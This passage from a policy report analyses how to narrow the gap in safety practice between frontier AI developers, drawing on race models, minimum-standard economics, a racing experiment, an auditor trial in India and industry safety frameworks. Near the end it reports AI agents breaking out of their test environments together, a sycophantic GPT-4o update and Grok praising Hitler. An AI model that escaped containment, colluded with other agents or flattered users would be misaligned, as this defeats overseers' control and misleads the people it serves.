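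| Capability lead | Winner's safety with no rule | With a cap of 0.15 | With a floor of 0.5 | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A regulator has to set the rule before it knows how close the race will be. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. If that range is 0 to 1, the lead exceeds 0.15 in 72 percent of races between two developers, but in only 44 percent of races among five. Their formula for the distribution of leads then gives the following chances of disaster, with enmity at 0.8:

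| Rule | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 79% |
| Cap of 0.15 | 25% | 51% |
| Floor of 0.5 | 21% | 34% |
| Both | 12% | 24% |

A different cap or floor would change the ranking of the two rules. But adding competitors weakens the cap more than the floor, because close races become more common.

Even a tight cap on the safety gap can fail if the regulator is slow. Suppose the front-runner's lead is 0.2, the cap is 0.15, the front-runner's safety level is 0.15 and the pursuer's is 0, which is lawful. The front-runner would prefer a safety level of 1, but if it goes above 0.2, it falls behind until the regulator forces the pursuer to raise its own level. If the race may end before then, the front-runner stays at 0.15.

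A tight cap also relies on the front-runner wanting to be safe. In the model, the front-runner gains nothing from more speed because it is already winning. If releasing earlier were worth more to it than the safety it gave up, it would cut its safety level to 0, and the cap would let the pursuer do the same. A floor prevents this because it doesn't depend on what either developer wants.

Another way to make the race safer is to reduce what a developer loses when a rival wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the race model with a pledge by every firm to give away part of any extremely large profits. In the model, firms value the causes that receive the money, so losing the race is less bad for them and enmity falls.

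Suppose each firm pledges half of the windfall and regards a donation as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.44, and the winner's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. Full safety would require a pledge of about 79 percent. Bova and colleagues found that firms gain most from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. However, the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, and the winner might be powerful enough to break its promise.

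### What developers know about each other

Enforcing any cap requires someone to inspect the companies, and what the inspection reveals could affect the race. Armstrong and colleagues compared races in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's. In their model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability. With two teams, enmity of 0.8 and capabilities between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 38 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows either capability, 63 percent when each knows only its own, and 59 percent when each knows both.

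In a race where capabilities are public, a team that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety, whereas a team that knows nothing about capabilities has to settle for a middling level of safety. Publishing safety scores need not do the same harm, because the effect comes from knowing capabilities. But safety and capability results are hard to separate, since a test of whether a model can help build a weapon also measures its capability. An inspector under a cap would therefore have a reason to publish the safety result and keep the capability result confidential.

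A newer model suggests the opposite. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the firms can race forever if risk is low but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. This probably differs from Armstrong's result because firms in the newer model choose repeatedly. Each can hold back on condition that the other does, which only works if it can see whether the other has.

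AI developers release many systems in succession, so the newer model seems closer to their situation on this point. Neither model would be of much use if a single breakthrough decided the contest.

In the same model, faster safety research may not end the race. When the hazard rises in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, racing remains a possible outcome even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

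### When developers copy whoever is winning

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assumed that developers imitate those who are doing well, whereas Armstrong's teams calculate perfectly. In their simulation, players from a population of 100 race each other in pairs over many rounds. Players earn a small income each round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize. A safe player pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed, *v*, but loses everything with probability *p*.

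Han and colleagues distinguish an early regime, in which the prize is close enough to outweigh the income along the way, from a late regime, in which it is too distant to matter much. In the early regime, two safe players finish together and share the prize. Two unsafe players also share the prize and finish sooner, but they may lose it. Per round, the unsafe pair earns *v*(1 − *p*) times as much as the safe pair, where *v* is the speed of unsafe players relative to safe ones and *p* is the probability that they lose the prize. The players are therefore better off if all are safe whenever *p* is above 1 − 1/*v*, which is 0.33 when *v* is 1.5.

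However, an unsafe player that races a safe one takes the whole prize. Because of this temptation, imitation spreads safe behaviour only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), which is 0.78 for the same speed. This gives three zones:

- When the risk of disaster is above 0.78, players become safe without any regulation.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, they would all be better off safe but become unsafe, so regulation helps.
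- Below 0.33, they become unsafe and are better off for it, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm.

The last conclusion needs care because it counts only the players' welfare. At a disaster risk of 0.3, the unsafe pair earns 5 percent more than the safe pair. Han and colleagues obtain the same zones in the early regime when the racers share the damage, but people outside the race could suffer too. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the whole prize is worth, the risk above which safety is better overall would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, and larger outside damage would lower it further. The zone in which regulation does harm may therefore be very small for catastrophic risks.

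With more than two competitors, there are no longer any conditions under which they become safe on their own, because a larger group is more likely to include one that cuts corners and wins.

The simulation also includes a basic form of enforcement, in which the unsafe player may be caught in any round and lose that round's income. In the early regime, even losing the income from every later round makes no difference to the boundaries, because the prize is so much larger. A cap enforced by a fine based on current sales would have the same weakness. The penalty would need to put the prize at risk, for example by blocking the release of the new model. In the late regime, steady income matters more, so detection becomes the main influence on behaviour.

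Some of the players start safe and then copy their rival's last move, much as a developer might if its safety framework lets it relax when rivals do. In the early regime, the threat of being copied doesn't deter the unsafe player, whose head start from the opening round is enough to win the prize. In the late regime, copying works better than constant safety when detection is unlikely. People who played a simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also responded to their rival's last move.

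Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, kept this game but changed who plays whom. In the original, any player can meet any other. Placing players on a grid with four neighbours each changed almost nothing. On networks where a few players have very many connections and most have few, safe behaviour in the early regime became much more common in the zone where regulation would otherwise be needed, though some need for regulation remained.

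They also made some players permanently safe, beginning with the best connected. In the early regime, a few such players led many others to act safely. In the late regime, making only the best-connected player permanently safe was usually enough to convert a whole population of about a thousand. If this held for AI, a regulator could concentrate on a few central companies and rely on the others to imitate them.

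There are two reasons to doubt this approach. First, a player's success in this model is the sum of its winnings against all its neighbours, so well-connected players look very successful and others copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's winnings by its number of neighbours, the results went back to roughly those of the original game. Second, frontier AI has perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all competing with one another, so it resembles the original game more than a network of a thousand players. This approach also relies on laggards choosing to follow, whereas a cap acts on them directly.

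### Minimum standards when customers pay for quality

Race models leave out customers, who might reward a careful developer. Economic models of minimum quality standards include them. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland studied markets in which sellers know the quality of their products and buyers do not.

The example developers Alder, Birch and Cedar have safety scores of 9, 6 and 2. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they pay each developer only what the average score, 5.7, is worth to them. That does not cover the cost of Alder's precautions, so Alder cuts back or leaves the market. If it leaves, the average falls to 4, and Birch has the same problem. Leland showed that this decline is a general feature of such markets. A minimum safety standard can halt it by removing the worst sellers or making them improve, which raises what buyers are willing to pay.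 He found that such a standard increases welfare in some cases but not all.

In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger agreed that the decline is general and that a minimum standard may or may not be worthwhile. But some of Leland's other conclusions failed when Metzger assumed that suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs, meaning the earnings they give up by staying in the market. Under that assumption, quality is not always too low and licensing is not always desirable. So buyers' inability to see safety does not by itself justify a minimum standard. The case for one is stronger when the harm falls on people who are not buyers.

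Leland also found that if an industry sets its own standard, the standard will probably be too high, since a demanding requirement keeps out competitors. This supports David Sacks's complaint about regulatory capture. A cap tied to the leader's score would make the problem worse, because the leader could raise the standard without persuading a regulator.

According to a Healthcare Economist blog post on Leland's paper, Leland thought certification would probably do better than licensing. Certification lets buyers identify good sellers and still choose a cheaper one. This works when the buyer bears the consequences of that choice. A company that buys an uncertified AI model because it is cheap may be satisfied with it even if the model helps someone else launch a cyberattack. Formal models of certification for AI developers appear to be rare, so it is unclear how far Leland's view applies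 to AI.

In Leland's model, buyers cannot see quality. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, assumed that they can and studied how a minimum standard affects the quality gap between sellers. His firms first pay a fixed cost to develop a product of some quality, then compete on price. They prefer to offer different qualities because they would have to compete harder on price if their products were similar.

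A minimum standard forces the low-quality firm to improve, which brings it closer to its rival. The high-quality firm already met the standard, but it then improves too, to regain some distance. It improves less than the low-quality firm, so the gap narrows and both products are better than before. A fixed floor therefore achieves the aim of a cap on the safety gap without tying any firm's obligations to a rival's score. Ronnen noted that the results especially favour minimum standards for safety products, because other people benefit too.

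Some of this applies to AI. Much of the cost of testing and securing a model is fixed, because the developer pays it once however many customers it has. But the high-quality firm improves only because customers notice the difference and pay for it. If they can't see how well a company guards its model weights, it gains nothing by moving further ahead, and the minimum standard improves only the least safe companies' practices.

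Later economists changed other assumptions and got less favourable results. In Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000), firms choose how much to sell and the market sets the price, and a mild standard always reduces total welfare. This may matter for AI, where computing power limits how much a company can sell. But his measure of welfare would not include the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe, so his result is of little use for judging rules aimed at extreme risks.

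Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality Products?*, considered firms that sometimes cheat on a reputation for high quality after an unexpected rise in costs. Earlier work had found that a minimum quality standard always benefits buyers of high-quality products, but this may not hold when some firms cheat. Models that assume perfect compliance leave out such cheating, which is a serious omission for AI.

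Narrowing the gap in quality between firms may also make collusion more likely, because sellers of similar products find it easier to keep up an unspoken agreement on prices.

### How a weak rule can make AI less safe

The models described so far treat each developer as making a whole product. In practice, one company often builds a general AI model and others adapt it, for example to screen patients. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled this chain in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a minimum safety standard can lower safety.

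A general developer first brings the product to some safety level, and a specialist then adds to it. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so doubling a contribution quadruples its cost. The product earns revenue equal to its final safety level, which the two firms share. If they split it equally and no rule applies, each adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.5. The general developer receives 0.25, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

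Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver at least 0.49, slightly below what the market was already achieving, and requires nothing of the general developer. The general developer can stop investing in safety. The specialist must then reach 0.49 alone, but it still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in business. The general developer receives 0.245 and spends nothing, so it is better off, but the product is less safe than without the rule.

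If the firms split revenue equally, the paper's formulas imply that any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by a quarter at the lower end of that range. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak floor backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their own worked example, the firms also bargain over the split, and the specialist ends up with no profit.

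A floor at or above the level that the market already reaches cannot backfire in this way. The regulator can also avoid the problem by setting suitable floors for both firms. With a minimum of 0.5 for the general developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both firms wanted to invest more, but neither could trust the other to do so until the rule made their promises credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms call for regulation.

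Both effects rely on customers paying for safety, since only safety raises revenue in the simple version. Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 versions in which firms invest in performance as well, and found that some floors backfired while others helped both firms. Backfiring also requires that the specialist can make up for what the general developer leaves out. That is plausible for filtering harmful answers in a medical chatbot, but much less plausible for protecting the weights of the general model, which the specialist may never hold.

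A cap on the gap among specialists could go wrong in the same way. If every specialist relied on the same general model and its developer relaxed its safety practices, all of them would start from a lower level of safety. Their products could become less safe without the gap between them widening. A regulator would also have to measure safety at the companies that build the general models.

### Comparing each firm with its rivals

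The main economic theory of relative standards is yardstick competition, which Andrei Shleifer set out in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He considered a regulator that sets prices for several local monopolies, such as utilities, without knowing how cheaply each could operate. If the regulator bases a firm's price on that firm's own costs, the firm has little reason to cut them. Shleifer proposed basing each firm's price on the average costs of similar firms elsewhere. A firm can't change that average, so it keeps whatever it saves. Every firm then has a reason to cut costs to the efficient level, and the regulator learns that level from their costs.

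The useful idea for AI safety is to leave a developer's own score out of its reference point. If each developer's requirement is the average of its rivals' scores, a company cannot lower its own requirement by relaxing its safety practices, though it can still lower its rivals' requirements. If Alder scores 9, Birch 6 and Cedar 2, their requirements are 4, 5.5 and 7.5 respectively.

But a requirement alone would not produce Shleifer's result. Firms in his model profit from beating the yardstick, while a developer that exceeds a safety requirement only pays more. Alder could drop from 9 to 4, which would lower Birch's requirement from 5.5 to 3 and Cedar's from 7.5 to 5, and nothing in the rule would raise them again.

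A regulator could instead reward each developer for every point by which its safety score exceeds its rivals' average, and charge it for every point by which it falls short. Suppose the rate is 6 units of money per point, and a safety score of *s* costs *s*²/2. Each additional point costs more than the last, so a developer gains from raising its score until it reaches 6, whatever the others do. The charges on developers below their rivals' average fund the rewards for those above it. If all three developers reach 6, none of them pays or receives anything.

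Such a scheme would work only if the developers were comparable. A small company with one narrow model faces different risks from a company with hundreds of millions of users. Shleifer suggested adjusting for differences that the regulator can observe, but companies can dispute each adjustment. He also assumed that the regulator would let a firm fail if its costs were too high. A developer will know that a government that depends on its models for defence may not be willing to let it fail.

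The scheme's greatest weakness is collusion, as Shleifer recognised. In the example, each developer spends 18 to reach a score of 6 and receives nothing, because its rivals have done the same. If all three agreed to stay at 0, each would save the 18 and the payments would still be zero. The temptation to break this agreement protects the scheme, because a developer that went up to 6 alone would earn 36 for a cost of 18.

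Collusion is easier to sustain when there are few firms, when they deal with each other for years and when each can quickly see what the others are doing. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions. Regular public safety scores would help meet the third, because the next set of scores would reveal any developer that had quietly improved, and the others could respond. The regulator needs those scores to run the scheme, but it could keep them confidential and tell each company only its own result and yardstick.

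## What controlled experiments show about laggards and auditors

In most race models, a developer becomes less careful when its rival does, or when it is losing. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested both claims by putting people in a race. Han had also worked on the simulations in which players copy whoever is winning. The Future of Life Institute funded his part of the work.

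### A race between paid participants

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each participant played a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more in each round, whatever the rival chose. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units and the rival earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, each earned 2, and if both chose Safe, each earned 1. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

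Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to how often they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data, and both failed. They expected participants to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk to affect their choices, and measured it by asking each participant to pick one of six gambles. The gamble participants picked did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

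The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model's predictions. This group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, but the lower risk may not be the reason, because the researchers recruited the groups at different times and the mix of people changed. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. In regressions that adjust for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference between the groups is not statistically significant.

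The payoffs may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race, that move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback even in the 90 percent group. The player's expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 from a tie between two Safe players. Being slightly less safe than a careful rival therefore has a higher expected payoff at every level of risk in the experiment.

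### Copying a rival and falling behind

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, because anyone who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

They estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe, meaning its probability divided by the probability of choosing Safe, changed with the state of the race. The table gives their coefficients as multiples of those odds, so a value of 2 means the odds doubled and a value below 1 means they fell. The *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

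| Statistical model | After the rival chose Unsafe | For each step behind in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2.4 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.90 (*p* < 0.1) |
| Simple, with the player's first move | 2.3 (*p* < 0.001) | 0.94 (not significant) |
| Detailed | 1.9 (*p* = 0.001) | 1.27 (*p* = 0.113) |
| Detailed, with the player's first move | 1.8 (*p* = 0.002) | 1.34 (*p* = 0.048) |
| Preregistered | 1.3 (*p* = 0.057) | 1.33 (*p* = 0.064) |

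The simple models estimate one overall effect for each factor. The detailed and preregistered models let the effects depend on one another, so each of their figures applies to a particular situation. The figures for the rival's move are for a player who had just chosen Safe and was in a typical race position. The figures for race position are for cases where both players had just chosen Safe.

The stronger finding is that participants tend to copy their rival. Under the first four models, a participant with a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival chose Safe would have a 65 to 70 percent chance after the rival chose Unsafe. The effect is smaller and just misses statistical significance in the preregistered model, which gives each pair its own baseline because some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout.

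The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is statistically significant in only one of five models, and only narrowly. In the simple models, players who were behind were if anything slightly less likely to choose Unsafe. The detailed models suggest that this is because the effect of being behind depended on a player's previous choice. Among players who had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, each step ahead seems to have raised the odds of choosing it again by about a fifth, although this estimate is also uncertain.

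Fernández Domingos and Han warn that none of these figures isolates cause and effect, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race. Their model, which has four strategies, reproduces the broad pattern. In the model, players who always choose Unsafe do best when the maximum risk is 10 percent. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. But they chose the four strategies after seeing the results, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

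How well these results apply to companies depends on the finding. The participants were strangers playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how large any effect would be in a real company. They also saw their rival's choice after every round, whereas a developer rarely knows how long a competitor tested its model. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment left out harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for wanting a cap.

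Still, copying is plausibly a general tendency. Other researchers have found that many people copy their opponent's last move in repeated games of cooperation, and a competitor-contingent clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals do, makes the same response company policy. If developers behave like this, restraining the least careful one should also make the others safer. Publishing every lapse could have the opposite effect, by giving rivals something to copy. The experiment cannot show whether publishing lapses has this effect, because every participant could see the other's choices.

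Earlier experiments on contests also give some support to the idea that falling behind matters. The paper's review of them finds that people often take more risk when they are unlikely to win. But that research concerns general risk-taking, and few of the contests let risk build up over a repeated race.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The players in the race experiment always knew what their rival had done, but a regulator enforcing a cap would rely on reports, often from an auditor the company had hired. The best experimental evidence on whether such reports are honest comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

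Since 1996, a court order has required plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the experiment chose and paid a private firm to do its audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and reported to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The written rules were strict. An auditor could lose its certificate for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so at least some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

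Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
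- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Auditors had placed 73 percent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19 percent.

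The false reports hid how much the plants differed as well as how many were breaking the law. If AI auditors behaved the same way, most developers would appear to be just above the minimum, and a regulator enforcing a cap on the gap would find almost nobody too far behind the leader.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some still understated pollution, since 39 percent of the auditors' particle readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with only 14 percent of the colleges' readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported higher pollution at plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the terms on which auditors worked, rather than from better auditors taking part.

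The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The average also depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

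The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest fifth or so of the distribution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's record of penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70 percent when it was above ten times the limit. An honest report therefore put a very dirty plant at much greater risk of these penalties than a plant slightly over the limit.

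The dirtiest plants in the trial improved, and there is no sign that cleaner ones relaxed, although the estimates for individual parts of the distribution are imprecise. The trial therefore came close to narrowing a gap from the bottom. A fixed limit, honest reports and penalties that grew with the size of the violation were enough to achieve this, without tying any plant's obligations to what the cleanest plant was doing.

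### How far the audit result carries over to AI

This is the closest experimental test of auditor independence because it involved real companies and a regulator that could shut them down, checked each auditor's report against a second measurement, and measured the effects on pollution. In 2013, the researchers knew of no other reform that had changed the incentives of outside auditors so fundamentally. An AI auditor that a developer chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest, which is why proposals for AI auditing differ over who should hire the auditor.

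The main difference is that a second engineer can sample the same pipe. Tests of a released AI model can also be repeated, but nobody can repeat the weeks before a release to see whether the developer ignored a warning. To check an audit of a company's internal practices, another team would have to read the same records and interview the same staff.

Random assignment is also easier with many auditors than with few. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and the plants were similar enough for any firm to audit. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and each would need time to learn how a particular developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that an auditor should keep the same client for more than a year where learning the client's business is costly.

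The trial tested all four parts of the package together, so a government could not safely copy just one. An auditor could take higher pay without working harder if nobody checked the results, and checks would do less if companies could still choose auditors known for leniency. The only hint of a separate effect is a jump in reported pollution at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. This suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise it.

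The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers acknowledge that the people checking the auditors might eventually collude with them. Collusion is a greater danger in AI, where the assessors and the developers' safety staff would come from the same small profession.

Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant, against $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations and supported this one, the regulator responded by starting to change its rules to make audits independent.

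### Whether more inspections help

Gujarat's regulator also sent out its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial, run alongside the audit experiment, that doubled the rate of inspection at a randomly chosen group of plants. The regulator could not decide where the extra visits went. According to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, each plant in the group received at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, which comes to about three a year.

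Compliance rose only slightly, probably because the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose for itself. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the regulator normally inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the finding that extra random inspections did little, because it comes from a model of the regulator's behavior, which the experiment helped to calibrate.

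For AI, this favours concentrating inspectors on the developers that appear furthest behind. The existing safety scores are noisy, but they may be good enough for choosing whom to inspect, because a mistakenly low score would only waste some time. Using them to impose fines would be riskier, because the same error would punish a company that did nothing wrong.

Relying on targeting alone has drawbacks. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator's information about pollution was poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. A regulator that chooses whom to inspect can also be lenient with a politically useful company. Because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, a regulator could visit all of them regularly and use its discretion to decide where to spend extra time. Honest audits would improve those decisions by giving inspectors more reliable evidence of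 where to look.

Targeting also works only if the inspected company has something to lose. In the audit trial, plants slightly over the limit had little to fear and did not improve. A regulator that inspected the weakest AI developer every month but never delayed a release would probably see little improvement either.

### What a test of the cap itself would involve

None of these three experiments included a cap. The players in the race faced no rule, and the plants in Gujarat faced fixed limits. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest extending their design to monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns, and a cap could be added to the same game.

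Suppose a rule let each player make at most one more Unsafe move than their rival. Given the game's payoffs, most of the temptation to choose Unsafe would remain. The first player to choose it would be half a step ahead and on course to win the whole prize. The rival could catch up by choosing Unsafe too, which would allow the first player to choose it again. Both could end up choosing Unsafe in every round without breaking the rule. A floor that allowed each player at most two Unsafe moves would prevent this, though both players would probably use the two.

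Calculating players would do that, but real participants often behaved differently. Many chose Safe when a single Unsafe move would have won them the prize, and people who copy a careful rival might never begin the slide. Researchers could test this by running the same race with no rule, with the cap and with the floor, and comparing how often people choose Unsafe and how far apart they finish. The cap would be levelling down if it narrowed the difference between players while total Unsafe play stayed the same or rose.

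## What customers, investors, insurers and rivals have done to safety practice

The experiments on racing left out customers. A real developer also has to sell a product, raise money and hire staff, and the people it depends on could penalize it for carelessness. If they did so reliably, the safety gap would close without a cap.

Anthropic built its strategy on this idea, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "Race to the Top". He describes it as showing that responsible practices are possible and "using market-like forces" to spread them. In his account, a careful developer publishes its safety techniques, so rivals can adopt them. Its reputation attracts good researchers, so rivals have to match its practices to hire them. Its published risk analyses help the public judge the whole industry. He says customers and the media sometimes put the same pressure on rivals as recruits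 do.

Amodei accepts that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks that is a poor trade while even Anthropic's safety practices are "woefully inadequate". Amodei doesn't claim that competition is enough, and wants legislation as well.

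### How far rivals copied the safety frameworks

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no law required one. Within three months, OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which credited other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. METR counted twelve frameworks by the end of 2025.

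OpenAI's quick response fits Amodei's account well. Later frameworks are harder to credit to competition, because governments had stepped in. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit, 17 months after Anthropic's. More recently, companies have also been writing for regulators. OpenAI says its separate Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice.

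Neither competition nor the Seoul promise improved safety practice at the companies furthest behind. Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) both signed in Seoul, but neither has published a safety framework. Most of the companies that copied Anthropic were already close to it in safety practice, so copying improved the middle of the field more than the bottom.

Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its safety commitments. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. By July, the four highest scorers in the Future of Life Institute's index had all weakened their pledges. The institute's reviewers did not establish who copied whom, and OpenAI had loosened its framework ten months before Anthropic did.

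### Faults that buyers notice and disasters that fall on others

Developers fix some faults quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had begun to flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Every user could see the problem, it made the product worse for them, and they could easily switch to a rival's chatbot.

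Business customers apply similar pressure on data protection because their own data is at stake. They commonly ask a software supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how well the company protects its customers' data. The leading AI developers have obtained these reports.

Buyers have much less reason to ask whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts judged users and the general public the most vulnerable, but gave the makers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues call this a form of moral hazard, because those who could prevent the harm would not suffer most of it.

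A self-interested buyer would pay little to prevent a disaster whose harm is spread across the world. In a hypothetical case, suppose one developer's precautions cut the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. They would be worth $1 billion a year to the world, or about 12 cents per person if spread evenly over eight billion people. A subscriber who pays $240 a year and cares only about their own share of the risk would switch to a careless rival if the precautions raised the price by even 1 percent, or $2.40.

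Safety precautions can be expensive. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after some of its models misbehaved. The extra computing makes the product slower or more expensive, and customers would notice either change sooner than the safety benefit.

Some buyers do care about harm to strangers, and some companies fear being linked to a disaster, but they would still need to know which developer is more careful. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that companies using its downloadable models can adapt them and build in whatever safety controls they need. This may appeal to a bank that wants control over its own chatbot, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model and leaving the controls out.

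### Whether scandals cost developers money

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of their test environments together, former researchers' warnings spread widely online, and employees resigned. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT plan because existing customers' heavy use of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had left it short of computing power. Some customers may have left over safety, but too few to relieve the shortage.

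A company with more demand than it can serve loses little when a few customers leave, so this case is a weak test of consumer pressure. xAI is a better test because it has had several public scandals and is among the laggards on most measures.

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. xAI deleted the posts, apologised and changed Grok's instructions. Six days after the posts appeared, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Google and Anthropic.

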